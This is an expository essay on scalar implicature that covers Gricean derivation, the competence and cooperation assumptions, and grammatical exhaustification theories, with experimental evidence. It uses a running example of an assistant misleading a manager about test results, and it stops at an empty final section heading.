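# When listeners doubt the speaker: scalar implicature, speaker knowledge and trust, and what this means for misleading but true answers from AI

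## What a scalar implicature is and what it takes for granted about the speaker

A listener draws a scalar implicature when they hear a weaker statement and infer that a stronger one, which the speaker could have made, is false. The textbook example uses the word "some". Suppose a manager asks her assistant how the tests on a new software release went, and he answers, "Some of the tests passed." She will usually conclude that not all of them did, and hold the release back. This inference belongs to pragmatics, the study of how listeners get from what a sentence means to what the speaker means by saying it.

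Suppose there were forty tests. The assistant's sentence is true whether three, thirty-nine or all forty passed. On the literal reading, which includes only what the words guarantee, at least one test passed and possibly all. The manager adds "not all" herself. We can tell this because the assistant could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting himself, whereas "in fact, none of them did" would contradict what he just said.

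So on a day when all forty tests passed, a true sentence can give the manager a false belief, depending on what she assumes about the man who said it.

### Grice's principle and maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguished what a person says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the person implicates by saying it. In his first example, someone says that a friend who has started work at a bank likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. By mentioning prison at all, the speaker hints that the friend might be tempted to commit a crime, but doesn't say so.

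To explain such cases, Grice proposed a cooperative principle. People in a conversation normally expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He placed several maxims under this principle, and two of them matter most for "some". Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The other maxims concern relevance and clarity. Grice thought that the same expectations govern practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, and a cook who needs sugar expects to be given sugar rather than salt.

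Cooperation in this sense requires only a shared immediate aim. Grice remarks that two people mending a car can share the aim of getting it to run even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Likewise, the assistant could want the manager's job and still cooperate, provided he answers her question properly.

Applied to the release, the account runs roughly as follows. The manager wants to know whether she can ship. "All of the tests passed" would have settled it and takes no longer to say. An assistant who knew that all had passed, and who respected the maxim of quantity, would have said so. He didn't, and she infers that not all did. (The full derivation has more steps.)

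Two features of implicatures follow from Grice's account. First, a speaker can cancel an implicature, because the listener reached it by assuming that the speaker was cooperating, and a speaker is free not to cooperate. The speaker can cancel it explicitly by adding a clause, or the context can cancel it. Second, an implicature attaches to the act of saying something, so a sentence can be true while what the speaker implicates with it is false. Every misleading use of "some" depends on this second feature, which Grice mentions almost in passing in a list of the properties that implicatures must have.

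### Alternatives and scales

To reason this way, the manager has to compare the answer with an alternative, which is a statement the speaker could have made instead. The words "some", "most" and "all" provide such alternatives because they form a scale from weaker to stronger, an idea that Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, credit to the linguist Laurence Horn. If all forty tests passed, then some did, but not the reverse. A listener who hears a weaker word can therefore ask why the speaker did not use a stronger one.

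Other scales are ad hoc, meaning that they exist only in a particular context. Porrini and colleagues describe two boxes, one holding a hat and the other a hat and a scarf. A person who asks for "the box with a hat" will get the first, although both boxes fit the description. The software release has ad hoc scales too. If the manager knows that the suite contains unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and integration tests, which check whether the pieces work together, then "the unit tests passed" suggests that the integration tests did not. She compares the two because both sets of tests matter to her decision, not because the meanings of the phrases are linked.

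Grice's derivation needs to explain why the manager considers "all" in particular, since many other statements are also stronger than "some of the tests passed", such as "several passed", "thirteen per cent passed" or "some passed at the first attempt". By the same reasoning, the manager should deny each of these because the assistant didn't say it, yet nobody who hears "some" concludes that it was not several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* presses this as an objection to Grice's whole method, arguing that the derivation looks convincing only to people who already know which conclusion to expect. The objection has force, and a defender of Grice needs an independent account of which alternatives count. But it challenges only the explanation of the inference. Both sides accept that people who hear "some" commonly take the speaker to mean "not all", and the encyclopedia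 itself treats the practice as a convention among speakers.

### Knowledge and cooperation

According to Porrini and colleagues, theorists who follow Grice broadly agree on three conditions for the inference: the speaker is cooperative, the speaker knows the facts, and the stronger alternative is relevant in the context. The relevance condition would have failed if the manager had asked only whether the test server was working, because "some of the tests passed" would have answered her and she would have had no reason to wonder about the rest. If she needs to know about all forty tests, that condition is met, and the two conditions on the speaker remain.

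Grice's best-known illustration of the knowledge condition involves two people planning a trip through France. One wants to visit a friend and asks where he lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is too little information to plan with. Grice explains that the speaker could have been more specific, as quantity requires, only by violating quality and saying something for which he had no adequate evidence. The listener therefore concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town it is. This is called an ignorance inference, and the assistant's sentence can also lead to one. Suppose it is ten in the morning and the manager knows that the test run finishes at noon. If the assistant says "Some of the tests passed," she will understand that some have passed so far and that he doesn't yet know about the others.

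The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further objects that Grice's reasoning alone does not settle which inference to expect. The French example and the standard treatment of "some" both start from the maxim of quantity, but the first ends in "he doesn't know" and the second in "it isn't so". The usual reply, which Porrini and colleagues also give, is that to reach the denial, the listener must also assume that the speaker knows whether the stronger alternative is true, or at least has a view on it. Linguists call this the competence assumption. The manager infers "not all" when she makes this assumption, and infers that the speaker doesn't know when she can't.

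The cooperation condition can fail in more than one way. A speaker may opt out openly. If the assistant answers that some of the tests passed and that he isn't allowed to say more, the manager knows she can't conclude anything about the rest. A speaker may also violate a maxim quietly, and then, as Grice observes, he is liable to mislead. For example, the assistant may know that all forty tests have passed but say, "Some of the tests passed," because he wants another week before the release for reasons of his own.

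Critics doubt that implicature needs cooperation, since many conversations take place between adversaries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implicates that he was not in the bank, though the prosecutor has no reason to think he is being cooperative. This is a problem for Grice's definition, which makes the presumption of cooperation part of what a conversational implicature is. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim that a listener who stops presuming cooperation loses her ground for believing what the speaker implicates. The jurors understand what the defendant implicates, but they may not believe it.

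### How an inference gets suspended

Suspension means that the listener does not end up believing the implicature, either because she never derived it or because she derived it and rejected it.

The distinction rests on the difference between understanding a message and accepting it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communicators want their audience to understand them and also to think or act accordingly, and that they can achieve the first without the second. At ten o'clock, with the run half finished, the manager doesn't take her assistant to mean "not all passed". At noon, if she knows he is trying to get another week, she may understand that he wants her to think not all passed, but not believe it.

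*Pragmatics and epistemic vigilance* (Mazzarella, 2015) describes two cases, adapted from an earlier paper by Sperber, in which the listener's doubt about the speaker arises at different points. Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter usually leaves at midnight. At half past eleven Carol says, "It's late." In one version John has been worrying about a parcel, so his first thought is that the delivery is late. But Carol knows nothing about any delivery and can't have meant that, so he rejects this interpretation before ascribing it to her and concludes that she is talking about the babysitter.

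In the other version, Carol is bored and wants John to believe they must go, although she has arranged for the babysitter to stay until one. John knows about the arrangement, but Carol doesn't know that he does. If he assumes she is honest, he will look for another sense of "late", perhaps late for the last train, and misunderstand her. He reaches the interpretation she intended only if he recognises that she means to deceive him, and then he isn't tempted to believe it.

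Sperber and colleagues held that listeners check trustworthiness after they have interpreted what was said. Mazzarella argues that these checks also help determine the interpretation. She relies on constructed examples and intuitions about them, which can show that such a process makes sense but not how often it happens. If she is right, we would expect listeners who doubt a speaker's knowledge not to draw the implicature, and listeners who recognise deceit to draw it but not believe it.

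The two forms of suspension can look identical, since in both cases the manager may say she can't tell whether any tests failed. But she learned from the half-finished run that her assistant doesn't know the outcome, and from his manoeuvring what he would like her to believe. A shrewd manager might find the latter more useful than the test results.

### Epistemic vigilance and truthful misleading

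Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks that guard people against being misinformed. People check whether a message is plausible and whether its source is reliable. On their account, a reliable informant has to be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. These two requirements are very close to the knowledge and cooperation that a scalar implicature takes for granted. Whether someone meets them depends on the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is usually a reliable source on Japanese prints, but a buyer should be more careful about her opinion of a print that she hopes to sell him.

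People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, which people do without hesitation while keeping some watch on the paths of others and paying closer attention when somebody lurches. They use the comparison to argue against the view, shared by truth-default theory, that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to question it. They ask how people would notice the prompt if they were not already keeping some watch. This is a fair question, but it leaves open how slight that watch may be.

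Truthful misleading means causing a false belief through statements that are each true, and it gives the content checks much less to catch than a lie does. Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, discuss the most closely related concept, the false implicature. A person who has finished a flatmate's new shampoo and admits to having used "some" of it has communicated something he believes to be false without saying anything false. Theorists disagree over whether that counts as lying, and Franke and colleagues distinguish false implicature from lying. Truthful misleading is broader, because it includes the slanted selection of true facts and need not be deliberate. An assistant who says "some" out of laziness when all forty tests passed leaves his manager with the same false belief as one who does it on purpose.

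If the manager checks the sentence against the test log, she will find passed tests that confirm it, but what she inferred from it is false. Franke and colleagues report an argument by the linguist Anne Reboul that listeners are less vigilant about implicatures, because the speaker has not firmly committed himself to them and because people tend to be less critical of conclusions they have drawn themselves. The speaker can also claim afterwards that he never meant the implicature, since he could always have cancelled it.

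If the manager doubts what her assistant knows, or what he is after, she no longer has grounds to infer "not all" and falls back on the literal reading. Her doubt spares her one false belief, but it doesn't tell her whether to ship, so she still has to ask a sharper question or read the whole log. If the assistant were honest and three tests really had failed, the same doubt would keep her from drawing a true conclusion that she needed.

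Franke and colleagues raise a puzzle about the extreme case in which everyone knows that the speaker is an opponent. A fully rational listener would see through a misleading implicature, and a fully rational speaker wouldn't attempt one. The manager, however, doesn't know whether the assistant is an opponent. Grice's recipe for working out an implicature includes the step "there is no reason to suppose that he is not observing the maxims", and a quiet violation gives the listener no such reason. She hears the same five words in the same tone from the honest assistant and from the one who wants his extra week, so doubt can protect her only if something other than the sentence gives her a reason to doubt.

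## How listeners get from "she did not say all" to "not all"

John Stuart Mill described the inference from "some" to "not all" in 1865, more than a century before Grice published his account. The linguist Geurts quotes the passage in *Quantity Implicatures*. Mill imagines telling someone, "I saw some of your children to-day." The listener might fairly conclude that Mill did not see them all, because he would most likely have said so if he had. Mill adds that she can presume this only if she takes for granted that he knew whether the children he saw were all of them.

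Mill thus considered both conditions on the speaker. Linguists have since split his reasoning into separate steps, so we can see which step a particular doubt undermines.

### The derivation in five lines

Let K stand for "the speaker believes that". When the assistant tells his manager that some of the tests passed, she can reason as follows:

1. He said "some of the tests passed" and not "all of the tests passed".
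2. He is cooperative and she needs to know, so if he believed that all had passed, he would have said so. Hence he does not believe it: not-K(all).
3. He has a belief about the matter one way or the other: K(all) or K(not-all).
4. Line 2 rules out the first half of line 3, so he believes that not all of them passed: K(not-all).
5. If he is right, not all of the tests passed.

Line 2 gives the weak inference, not-K(all), and line 4 gives the strong inference, K(not-all). The formulas differ only in the position of "not". The weak inference is true both of an assistant who has seen three tests fail and of one who has seen only half the results, but the strong inference is true only of the first. The move from the weak inference to the strong one is the epistemic step, and the competence assumption in line 3 justifies it.

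Line 3 requires only an opinion, but line 5 also requires that opinion to be correct. If the assistant misreads the log and sincerely thinks three tests failed, the manager will reason correctly as far as line 4 and still end up with a false belief. Many linguists, including van Rooij and Schulz (2004) in *Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences*, avoid this complication by letting K mean "knows". Line 5 then follows at once, because nobody can know something false.

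### Why the maxims give only the weak inference

In 1979 the linguist Gerald Gazdar proposed that listeners go directly from line 1 to line 4. *Scalar implicatures in complex sentences* (Sauerland, 2004) describes the listener as replacing the scalar word with the next stronger one and concluding that the speaker is certain the resulting sentence is false. Scott Soames in 1982, and later Laurence Horn, objected that Grice's maxims support only a weaker conclusion. A speaker who obeys them may avoid "all" because he thinks it false or because he lacks the evidence to assert it. Soames and Horn suggested that people often also assume something like line 3, which would explain why Gazdar's stronger prediction so often looks right.

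The gap is easy to miss. Van Rooij and Schulz quote a derivation from Stephen Levinson's 1983 book in which the listener reasons that the speaker is not in a position to state the stronger sentence "and indeed knows that it does not hold". The maxims do not support the inference that the speaker knows this.

Sauerland called the two results primary and secondary implicatures and showed that a single sentence can require both. His example is "Kai had peas or broccoli last night." The speaker could have said "Kai had peas", "Kai had broccoli" or "Kai had peas and broccoli", all of which are stronger. By the reasoning of line 2, she is not certain of any of them. Suppose we strengthen the first of these results to say that she is certain Kai had no peas. Since she is certain he had one or the other, she would then have to be certain he had broccoli, but we have just inferred that she isn't.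 Sauerland's rule allows a strong inference only if it is consistent with the sentence and all the weak inferences. This blocks "no peas" and "no broccoli" but allows "not both". The listener therefore takes the speaker to know that Kai didn't have both vegetables, but not to know which one he had.

A listener can therefore assume that a speaker is competent about one alternative but not about another. Van Rooij and Schulz pointed out that a theory assuming full competence from the outset would have to treat an ordinary sentence like "Kai ate peas or broccoli" as unacceptable. A speaker who knew exactly what Kai ate, and who obeyed the maxim of quantity, would name the vegetable instead. On their account, the listener first applies the maxims, then assumes the speaker is as competent as the maxims and the listener's other knowledge allow. If the listener can't assume competence, she draws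 only the weak inference.

Geurts (2011), in *The Standard Recipe for Q-implicatures*, gave the procedure its usual name, partly because most of the literature had confined itself to inferences of this pattern. He also came to think that the recipe has the right steps in the wrong order. In his version, the listener starts by asking whether the speaker might believe "all", rather than why he didn't say it, and answers that he presumably doesn't, or he would have said so. The change helps with cases that involve no scale of words. If someone asks who is coming to a meeting and hears three names, she can ask whether the speaker thinks more than three people are coming, without first finding a particular word he might have used instead. Geurts's version still needs the same two assumptions about the speaker, so it is open to the same doubts.

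### What each doubt removes

If the manager has no idea whether her assistant has seen all the results, she can't assert line 3, and her reasoning stops at not-K(all). To reach an ignorance inference, she needs a reason to think that line 3 is false, such as knowing that the test run is only half finished. *Quantity matters* (van Tiel, 2014) sets out nearly the same five steps but uses "ignorance inference" differently, for the result of line 2, which is also true of a speaker who knows that "all" is false.

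Doubt about cooperation blocks the inference earlier, at line 2, which assumes that the assistant would have said "all" if he had believed it. If he wants another week before the release, he will say "some" whether there were forty passes or thirty-seven, so the manager can't infer anything about his beliefs from his avoiding "all", not even not-K(all). Knowing that he has read the entire log doesn't help her, because it establishes only that one half of line 3 is true, and she needs line 2 to tell which half.

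On Sauerland's account, to accept the sentence itself, the listener only has to assume that the speaker respects the maxim of quality. For the weak inference she has to assume that he respects all the maxims, and for the strong inference she must also assume that he is competent. A speaker who misleads with true statements respects quality but ignores quantity, so the assumption behind the weak inference is false.

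Line 2 does not strictly require goodwill, though. It depends on whether this speaker would have used the stronger statement had he believed it, and some self-interested speakers would. Suppose the assistant badly wants to ship today. He is as partial as a colleague who wants a delay, but he would gladly have said "all" had he believed it, so when he says only "some", the manager has good reason to conclude that he doesn't.

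### Two predictions about an uncooperative speaker

Dulcinati and Pouscoulous point out in *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game* that Grice did not say what listeners expect from a speaker they know to be uncooperative. They still draw from his account the prediction that a rational listener should not derive a quantity implicature in this case, because the listener has no reason to expect such a speaker to respect the maxim of quantity.

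The prediction follows from Grice's definition of conversational implicature. The first clause requires that listeners presume the speaker is cooperating. The second, as the blog The Grice Club (2011) reproduces it, requires that they can reconcile his words with that presumption only by supposing that he thinks what is implicated. A speaker who is openly uncooperative therefore doesn't implicate "not all", but one who hides it does, just as an honest speaker would, because listeners still presume he is cooperating.

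Dulcinati and Pouscoulous use Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance to make the opposite prediction, that listeners derive the implicature regardless and may then refuse to believe it. The manager can use the five lines to reconstruct what her assistant wants her to think. Line 2 need not be true for this, because the assistant only has to expect her to rely on it. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous then tested the two predictions in a card game against an opponent.

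A defender of Grice could accept the second prediction and still keep the definition. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, distinguishes how an implicature comes to exist from how a hearer recovers it, and allows that a hearer may find an implicature in an utterance that has none according to the correct theory. If Grice's definition concerns only whether an implicature exists, a listener who grasps an opponent's hint does not refute it. Predicting that she will derive nothing requires the further assumption that she interprets utterances by working through the conditions in the definition.

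Kasmirli's opening example shows how hard it is to tell the two accounts apart using a single real case. In 1966, a lawyer for the creditors of Samuel Bronston's bankrupt film company asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The lawyer inferred that Bronston had never had a personal account and moved on. A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973, holding that it was the questioner's job to challenge an unresponsive answer. The two men were on opposite sides, yet the lawyer understood the implicature and believed it. But a witness has a duty to answer, and the lawyer may have presumed that Bronston was doing so, in which case Grice's condition was met.

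### Where the competence assumption comes from

Under Van Rooij and Schulz's rule, the listener assumes that the speaker is competent unless this conflicts with the maxims or with what else the listener knows. Mill's wording is more demanding, because the listener has to presuppose that the speaker must have known. The two differ most when the speaker is a stranger and the listener has no information about whether they are competent.

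People seem to draw the inference readily, even from strangers. Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009), in *Embedded implicatures?!?*, gave French art students short statements by named speakers and told them nothing else about the speakers, including whether they had access to the facts. One speaker said that Fred had heard some of the Verdi operas. When asked whether they would infer that he hadn't heard all of them, 93 per cent of the students in one experiment and 94 per cent in another said yes. These high figures may overstate how often people draw the inference unprompted, because the question itself included the word "all".

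The figure also doesn't show whether the students assumed that the speaker knew or just didn't think about the speaker. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that it would make computational sense for the mind to have a dedicated module for common scalar implicatures, and that this module might ignore what the speaker is likely to know. If so, line 3 is not an assumption about this particular speaker. Geurts rejects the idea that quantity implicatures hold by default, though it is tempting for sentences like Mill's.

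Porrini and colleagues tested whether the speaker matters even when the task gives people no reason to think about one. The 195 participants used a description such as "some of the symbols are stars" to pick the winning card out of two. In the critical rounds, one card was face up and showed only stars, and the other was covered. Anyone who took "some" to mean "not all" had to choose the covered card. About half believed they were playing with a knowledgeable and cooperative partner, while the others saw the descriptions with no mention of a partner. Participants who believed they had a partner drew the implicature more often overall, which is hard to explain if listeners ignore the speaker. But because the partner was both knowledgeable and cooperative, we can't tell from this comparison which quality made the difference.

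Even with a stranger, a listener often has better grounds for line 3 than a default assumption, because the topic may guarantee that the speaker knows. In Van Tiel's example, someone asks who was at the door, hears "John", and concludes that nobody else was there, since the speaker plausibly knows who was. Similarly, a person who says "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars" presumably knows his own terms, so the listener can infer that he won't pay unconditionally.

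The form of an answer can also lead listeners to drop the assumption that the speaker is competent. Van Rooij and Schulz discuss the reply "Not Peter" to the question "Who called yesterday?" They report that many English speakers understand it to mean that Peter didn't call and that, for all the person answering knows, others did. Someone who knew who had called would have named the callers.

Finally, the listener can rely on the speaker being cooperative. An assistant who has seen only half of the results can say "some so far" or "at least some" with little extra effort. He can also say "some or all", which Meyer, in *Ignorance and Grammar*, analyses as conveying ignorance through grammar. If he is cooperative and uses none of these, the manager has some reason to think that he has seen everything. This reasoning works for complete strangers, but it fails with a speaker who doesn't realise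 how little he has seen. It also makes line 3 depend partly on the same goodwill as line 2, so a manager who begins to doubt her assistant's motives may lose her grounds for both.

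## The grammatical account and its tests

Some linguists think that grammar, rather than reasoning about the speaker, produces "not all". On their view, the sentence can have two meanings, one of which includes "not all", and the listener uses her beliefs about the speaker only to decide which one he intended. Danny Fox set out a version of this theory in 2007, and Gennaro Chierchia, Fox and Benjamin Spector developed it in a 2012 handbook chapter.

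### A silent "only"

The theory adds one item to the grammar, a silent operator that means roughly "only". Linguists write it as exh, short for exhaustification. A speaker can attach it to a sentence S or leave it out, and its rule is:

exh(S) is true if S is true and every excludable alternative to S is false.

For the assistant's sentence the alternative is "all of the tests passed", which gives:

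exh(some of the tests passed) = some of the tests passed, and not all of them did.

If all forty tests passed, the plain sentence is true and the exhaustified one is false. The rule does not refer to what anyone knows or wants.

The word "excludable" is there because of sentences like Sauerland's "Kai had peas or broccoli". If exh denied both "Kai had peas" and "Kai had broccoli", the result would contradict the sentence. In 2007, Fox proposed collecting the largest sets of alternatives that one can deny together without contradiction, and letting exh deny only the alternatives that belong to every set. Here one set contains "peas" and "peas and broccoli", and the other contains "broccoli" and "peas and broccoli". They share only "peas and broccoli", so the sentence comes to mean that Kai had one or the other but not both. Sauerland's rule also gives "not both", but derives it from what the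 speaker is certain of.

Exhaustification still needs a list of alternatives, so the old question of why listeners consider "all" and not "several" is as much a problem for this theory as for Grice's.

### Strengthening inside a clause

The main reason for putting the operator in the grammar is that strengthening seems to happen inside parts of sentences. Suppose four teams wrote ten tests each, and the assistant reports, "Every team saw some of its tests pass." It could have said that every team saw all of its tests pass, so the Gricean derivation yields the conclusion that not every team did. But the sentence also seems to have a stronger reading, that every team had at least one failure. If three teams passed every test and the fourth failed three, the Gricean conclusion is true and the stronger reading is false.

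Grammar can produce the stronger reading by attaching exh inside the sentence, to the part about each team. Grice's account has difficulty producing it because the listener starts from a whole assertion and asks why the speaker didn't make a different one. Here, the assistant never asserted of any particular team that some of its tests passed.

Geurts and Pouscoulous doubted that the stronger reading exists. In the same paper as their Verdi experiment, they showed people a picture in which every square was connected to some circles but one square was connected to all of them. Nearly everyone accepted the sentence that all the squares were connected with some of the circles, although it is false on the stronger reading. Chemla and Spector replied in *Experimental detection of embedded implicatures* that the pictures were hard to decipher, and that participants could easily have overlooked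 the one square that made the stronger reading false. They also noted that Gricean theorists can get this reading by adding "some team saw all of its tests pass" to the alternatives that the listener denies, so even if people do hear the sentence this way, that doesn't decide between the grammatical and Gricean accounts.

"Some or all of the tests passed" is harder for Griceans to explain. English speakers usually find it odd to join two descriptions with "or" when one includes the other, as in "She lives in Paris or in France". Linguists call this Hurford's constraint. If all the tests passed, then some did, so "some or all" should sound odd too, but it sounds fine. Chierchia, Fox and Spector explained this by attaching exh to the first half, which turns the phrase into "some but not all, or all", so that neither half includes the other. But the speaker leaves open whether all the tests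 passed, so the listener can't have got "not all" by working out what he believes about them.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, accepted that such sentences pose a fundamental problem for existing probabilistic models of Gricean reasoning, and built a model that can handle them. In their model, speaker and listener begin unsure exactly what each word means and settle its meaning as they reason about each other. The model shows that a pragmatic theory can account for strengthening inside a clause. But it gives up the traditional idea that word meanings are fixed before the reasoning starts, which brings it somewhat closer to the grammatical account.

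### What the listener does with her beliefs about the speaker

On the grammatical theory, the manager hears an ambiguous sentence. To explain how she chooses a reading, *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity* (Fox, 2014) starts from a very simple version of Grice's maxim, which requires speakers to convey all the relevant information they have. An assistant who obeyed it would have told her if he knew that all the tests had passed, or if he knew that some had failed. So if he obeys the maxim and intends the plain reading, he does not know whether all of them passed.

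This version of the maxim yields only ignorance inferences. Griceans avoid this result by limiting the maxim to a set of alternatives that includes "all" and leaves out "not all". Fox observes that this keeps the grammar simple but complicates the pragmatics, while his own theory does the reverse. He thinks only evidence can settle the choice between them.

Suppose it is noon and the manager knows that her assistant has read the whole log. The plain reading would imply that he doesn't know the outcome. She knows that he does, so she chooses the reading with exh. At ten o'clock, with half the results still to come, the plain reading fits what she knows about him. The competence assumption therefore still helps her work out which sentence he meant, but it is no longer a premise in deriving "not all".

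The theories are hard to tell apart because both predict fewer "not all" inferences when the speaker has seen only part of the facts. Both are also compatible with Porrini and colleagues' finding that people drew more implicatures when they believed they had a partner.

Meyer, in her dissertation of 2013, moved ignorance inferences into the grammar too. She proposed that every assertion begins with a silent K, meaning "the speaker believes that". The operator exh can then attach below K or above it:

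- K(exh(some passed)): he believes that some but not all of the tests passed.
- exh(K(some passed)): he believes that some passed, and he does not believe that all did.

These are the strong and weak inferences, which now differ in where exh attaches. For "some or all of the tests passed", the alternatives are "some of the tests passed" and "all of the tests passed". With exh above K, the sentence means that the speaker believes neither that all passed nor that only some did, so the listener learns from the grammar that the speaker doesn't know which is true.

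### The game show

Fox looked for a situation where everyone knows the speaker is not following the maxim of quantity. Grice had already mentioned a treasure hunt whose organiser says the prize is in the garden or in the attic. Nobody concludes that the organiser doesn't know which. But one prize can't be in two places, so the example can't show whether the inference "not both" disappears too.

Fox therefore imagined a television show with a hundred boxes, five of which contain a million dollars each. Contestants may choose a box at any time and keep what is in it. The host knows which five boxes contain money and sometimes gives a hint, but everybody understands that she is withholding most of what she knows. One of her hints is, "There is money in box 20 or 25."

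No contestant infers that the host doesn't know which of the two boxes has money in it. Fox thinks contestants may still infer that the boxes don't both have money. To test this, he imagines that someone opens them and finds a million dollars in each. A contestant could sensibly complain that the host's hint was wrong, because she said 20 *or* 25. The complaint would make no sense if she had said "20 or 25 or both". The same contrast appears if all the red boxes have money and she says that "some" of them do, compared with "some or all".

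If Fox's judgments are right, Grice's account has trouble explaining them. The second line of the derivation in the previous section assumes that the speaker would say the stronger thing if she believed it. The host would withhold it, since announcing that both boxes contain money would ruin the game. Without that line, the contestants can't derive "not both" in Grice's way, yet they seem to infer it. Fox's theory predicts this result, because the maxim produces the ignorance inference and grammar produces "not both". Meyer's account places both inferences in the grammar, so it must also explain why only "not both" survives.

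Fox changed the story so that the host receives only scraps of information and the contestants can't tell how much she has. They still don't infer from her hint that she is ignorant, so the ignorance inference doesn't disappear only when contestants already know that the host knows. "20 or 25" also still differs from "20 or 25 or both".

He distinguishes the show from a courtroom, where the two sides have opposed interests but the witness must still tell everything relevant. If a defendant says that a Swiss account is in his own name or his secretary's, the prosecutor can ask whether he seriously expects the court to believe he doesn't know which. The ignorance inference still arises in court, as a Gricean would predict. The maxim stops applying when both sides understand that the speaker may hold things back, and hostility alone doesn't create that understanding.

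The linguists Philippe Schlenker and Sasha Podobryaev suggested a Gricean reply to Fox. Perhaps the contestants pretend that the hint came from an imaginary speaker who does obey the maxim. From her words they infer that she doesn't know which box has the money, and that she believes they don't both have it. They then assume that the real host shares all her beliefs but may have more. So they conclude that the host also believes the boxes don't both have the money, but not that the host is ignorant of which one does.

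Fox finds this interesting but doubts the assumption about what carries over. If contestants imagine a speaker as similar to the host as possible, they should transfer the ignorance too whenever it is consistent with what they know, but in the modified show they don't. The reply also requires contestants to assume that the imaginary speaker has an opinion about "both", and the game gives them no particular reason to assume this.

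His remaining objection concerns a host who says, "I have been able to ascertain that there is money in box 20 or 25." Fox and three informants thought that if a recording later revealed she had ascertained it was box 20, a contestant could fairly accuse her of not being completely honest. They found the accusation out of place if she had only said that there was money in box 20 or 25. The grammatical theory, unlike the pretence account, predicts this contrast, because exh can strengthen "able to ascertain". This is the shakiest of Fox's observations, since his informants found even the acceptable complaint less acceptable than the earlier ones, and a reviewer who tried a similar example with "must" did not find the contrast.

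In 2022, Matthijs Westera published a different reply, which adds maxims about which possibilities a speaker should draw attention to. Such a maxim could still apply when the host is free to withhold information, since she can add "or both" without revealing where the money is. If she doesn't, listeners have some reason to set that possibility aside. Zumchak and Schwarz found a gap in Westera's solution and proposed two ways to fix it. They argue that either one means abandoning Grice's original idea that "not both" comes from a clash between quantity and quality. A pragmatic account may well be able to explain the game show, then, but probably not Grice's original version.

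### Experiments built to separate the theories

Fox's argument rests mostly on his own sense of which complaints are reasonable. In *Distinctions between primary and secondary scalar implicatures*, Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector (2019) looked for a difference that experiments could detect. They devised a task that distinguishes between the literal reading of "some", the weak inference and the strong inference.

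Participants could draw the strong inference even when the experimenters had not presented the speaker as well informed. According to Dieuleveut and colleagues, this counts against the classical Gricean view, on which listeners move from the weak inference to the strong one only if they take the speaker to be competent. The grammatical theory allows the result, but so do some recent game-theoretic models, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other at several levels. The result is also less of a problem for van Rooij and Schulz, whose listener assumes competence unless there is a reason not to, because a speaker who doesn't seem well informed may not seem ignorant either.

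The experiment also found all three readings for "some" and "almost", but only the literal and strong readings for numerals and plurals. If every strong inference began as a weak one, the weak reading should have appeared for numerals and plurals too. Dieuleveut and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups of expressions work differently, so evidence about "three" may not apply to "some".

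Hochstein, Bale and Barner (2017), in *Scalar implicature in absence of epistemic reasoning?*, tested people who often have difficulty reasoning about other minds. Earlier studies had found that autistic adolescents and adults draw scalar implicatures as often as other people. This would show that implicatures require no reasoning about what the speaker knows only if the autistic participants were incapable of such reasoning. To check whether they were, Hochstein and colleagues compared 18 autistic adolescents, aged 12 to 18, with 17 non-autistic adults.

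In one task a toy bear took a cup, a plate or both in front of two dolls, one of them blindfolded, and participants had to say which doll had said that the bear took "a cup or a plate". The autistic group picked the blindfolded doll 83 per cent of the time, a rate not reliably different from the adults'. They could therefore work out that a speaker who says "or" probably doesn't know which. They also matched the adults in a second task, which tested whether they took "or" to mean "not both".

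The groups differed in a third task. A figure called Farmer Brown looked into either two or three boxes. Participants could see that the first two contained, say, strawberries, but could not see into the third. The experimenter asked whether Farmer Brown knew what was in the third box, and went on only once the participant had answered correctly. Farmer Brown then said that "some" or "two" of the boxes had strawberries, and the experimenter asked whether there were strawberries in the third. The expected answer was "no" if he had looked inside it and "I don't know" if he hadn't.

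| | Expected answer when he had looked in all three boxes | Expected answer when he had looked in only two |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adolescents | 78% | 48% |
| Non-autistic adults | 75% | 83% |

When Farmer Brown made a "some" statement after seeing only two boxes, 79 per cent of the autistic participants' wrong answers were "no". The participants had just acknowledged that he didn't know what was in the third box, but they drew the implicature anyway.

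Hochstein and colleagues argue that, on a Gricean account, someone who ignores the speaker's knowledge should neither draw the implicature nor withdraw it, since both depend on reasoning about what the speaker knows. On the grammatical theory, people can strengthen the sentence first and may or may not go on to consider the speaker's knowledge, so they can draw the implicature without withdrawing it when they should. But a theory on which people draw scalar implicatures by default predicts the same pattern, as does a Gricean theory on which listeners assume the speaker is competent and are slow to give up that assumption.

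The study was also small and had no comparison group of non-autistic teenagers. IQ predicted performance in the third task, and adding a separate test of understanding other minds did not improve the prediction. If non-autistic teenagers made the same mistakes, we would learn less about autism from the result, but it would still show that people can reach "not all" without using what they know about the speaker.

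### What the dispute means for a distrustful listener

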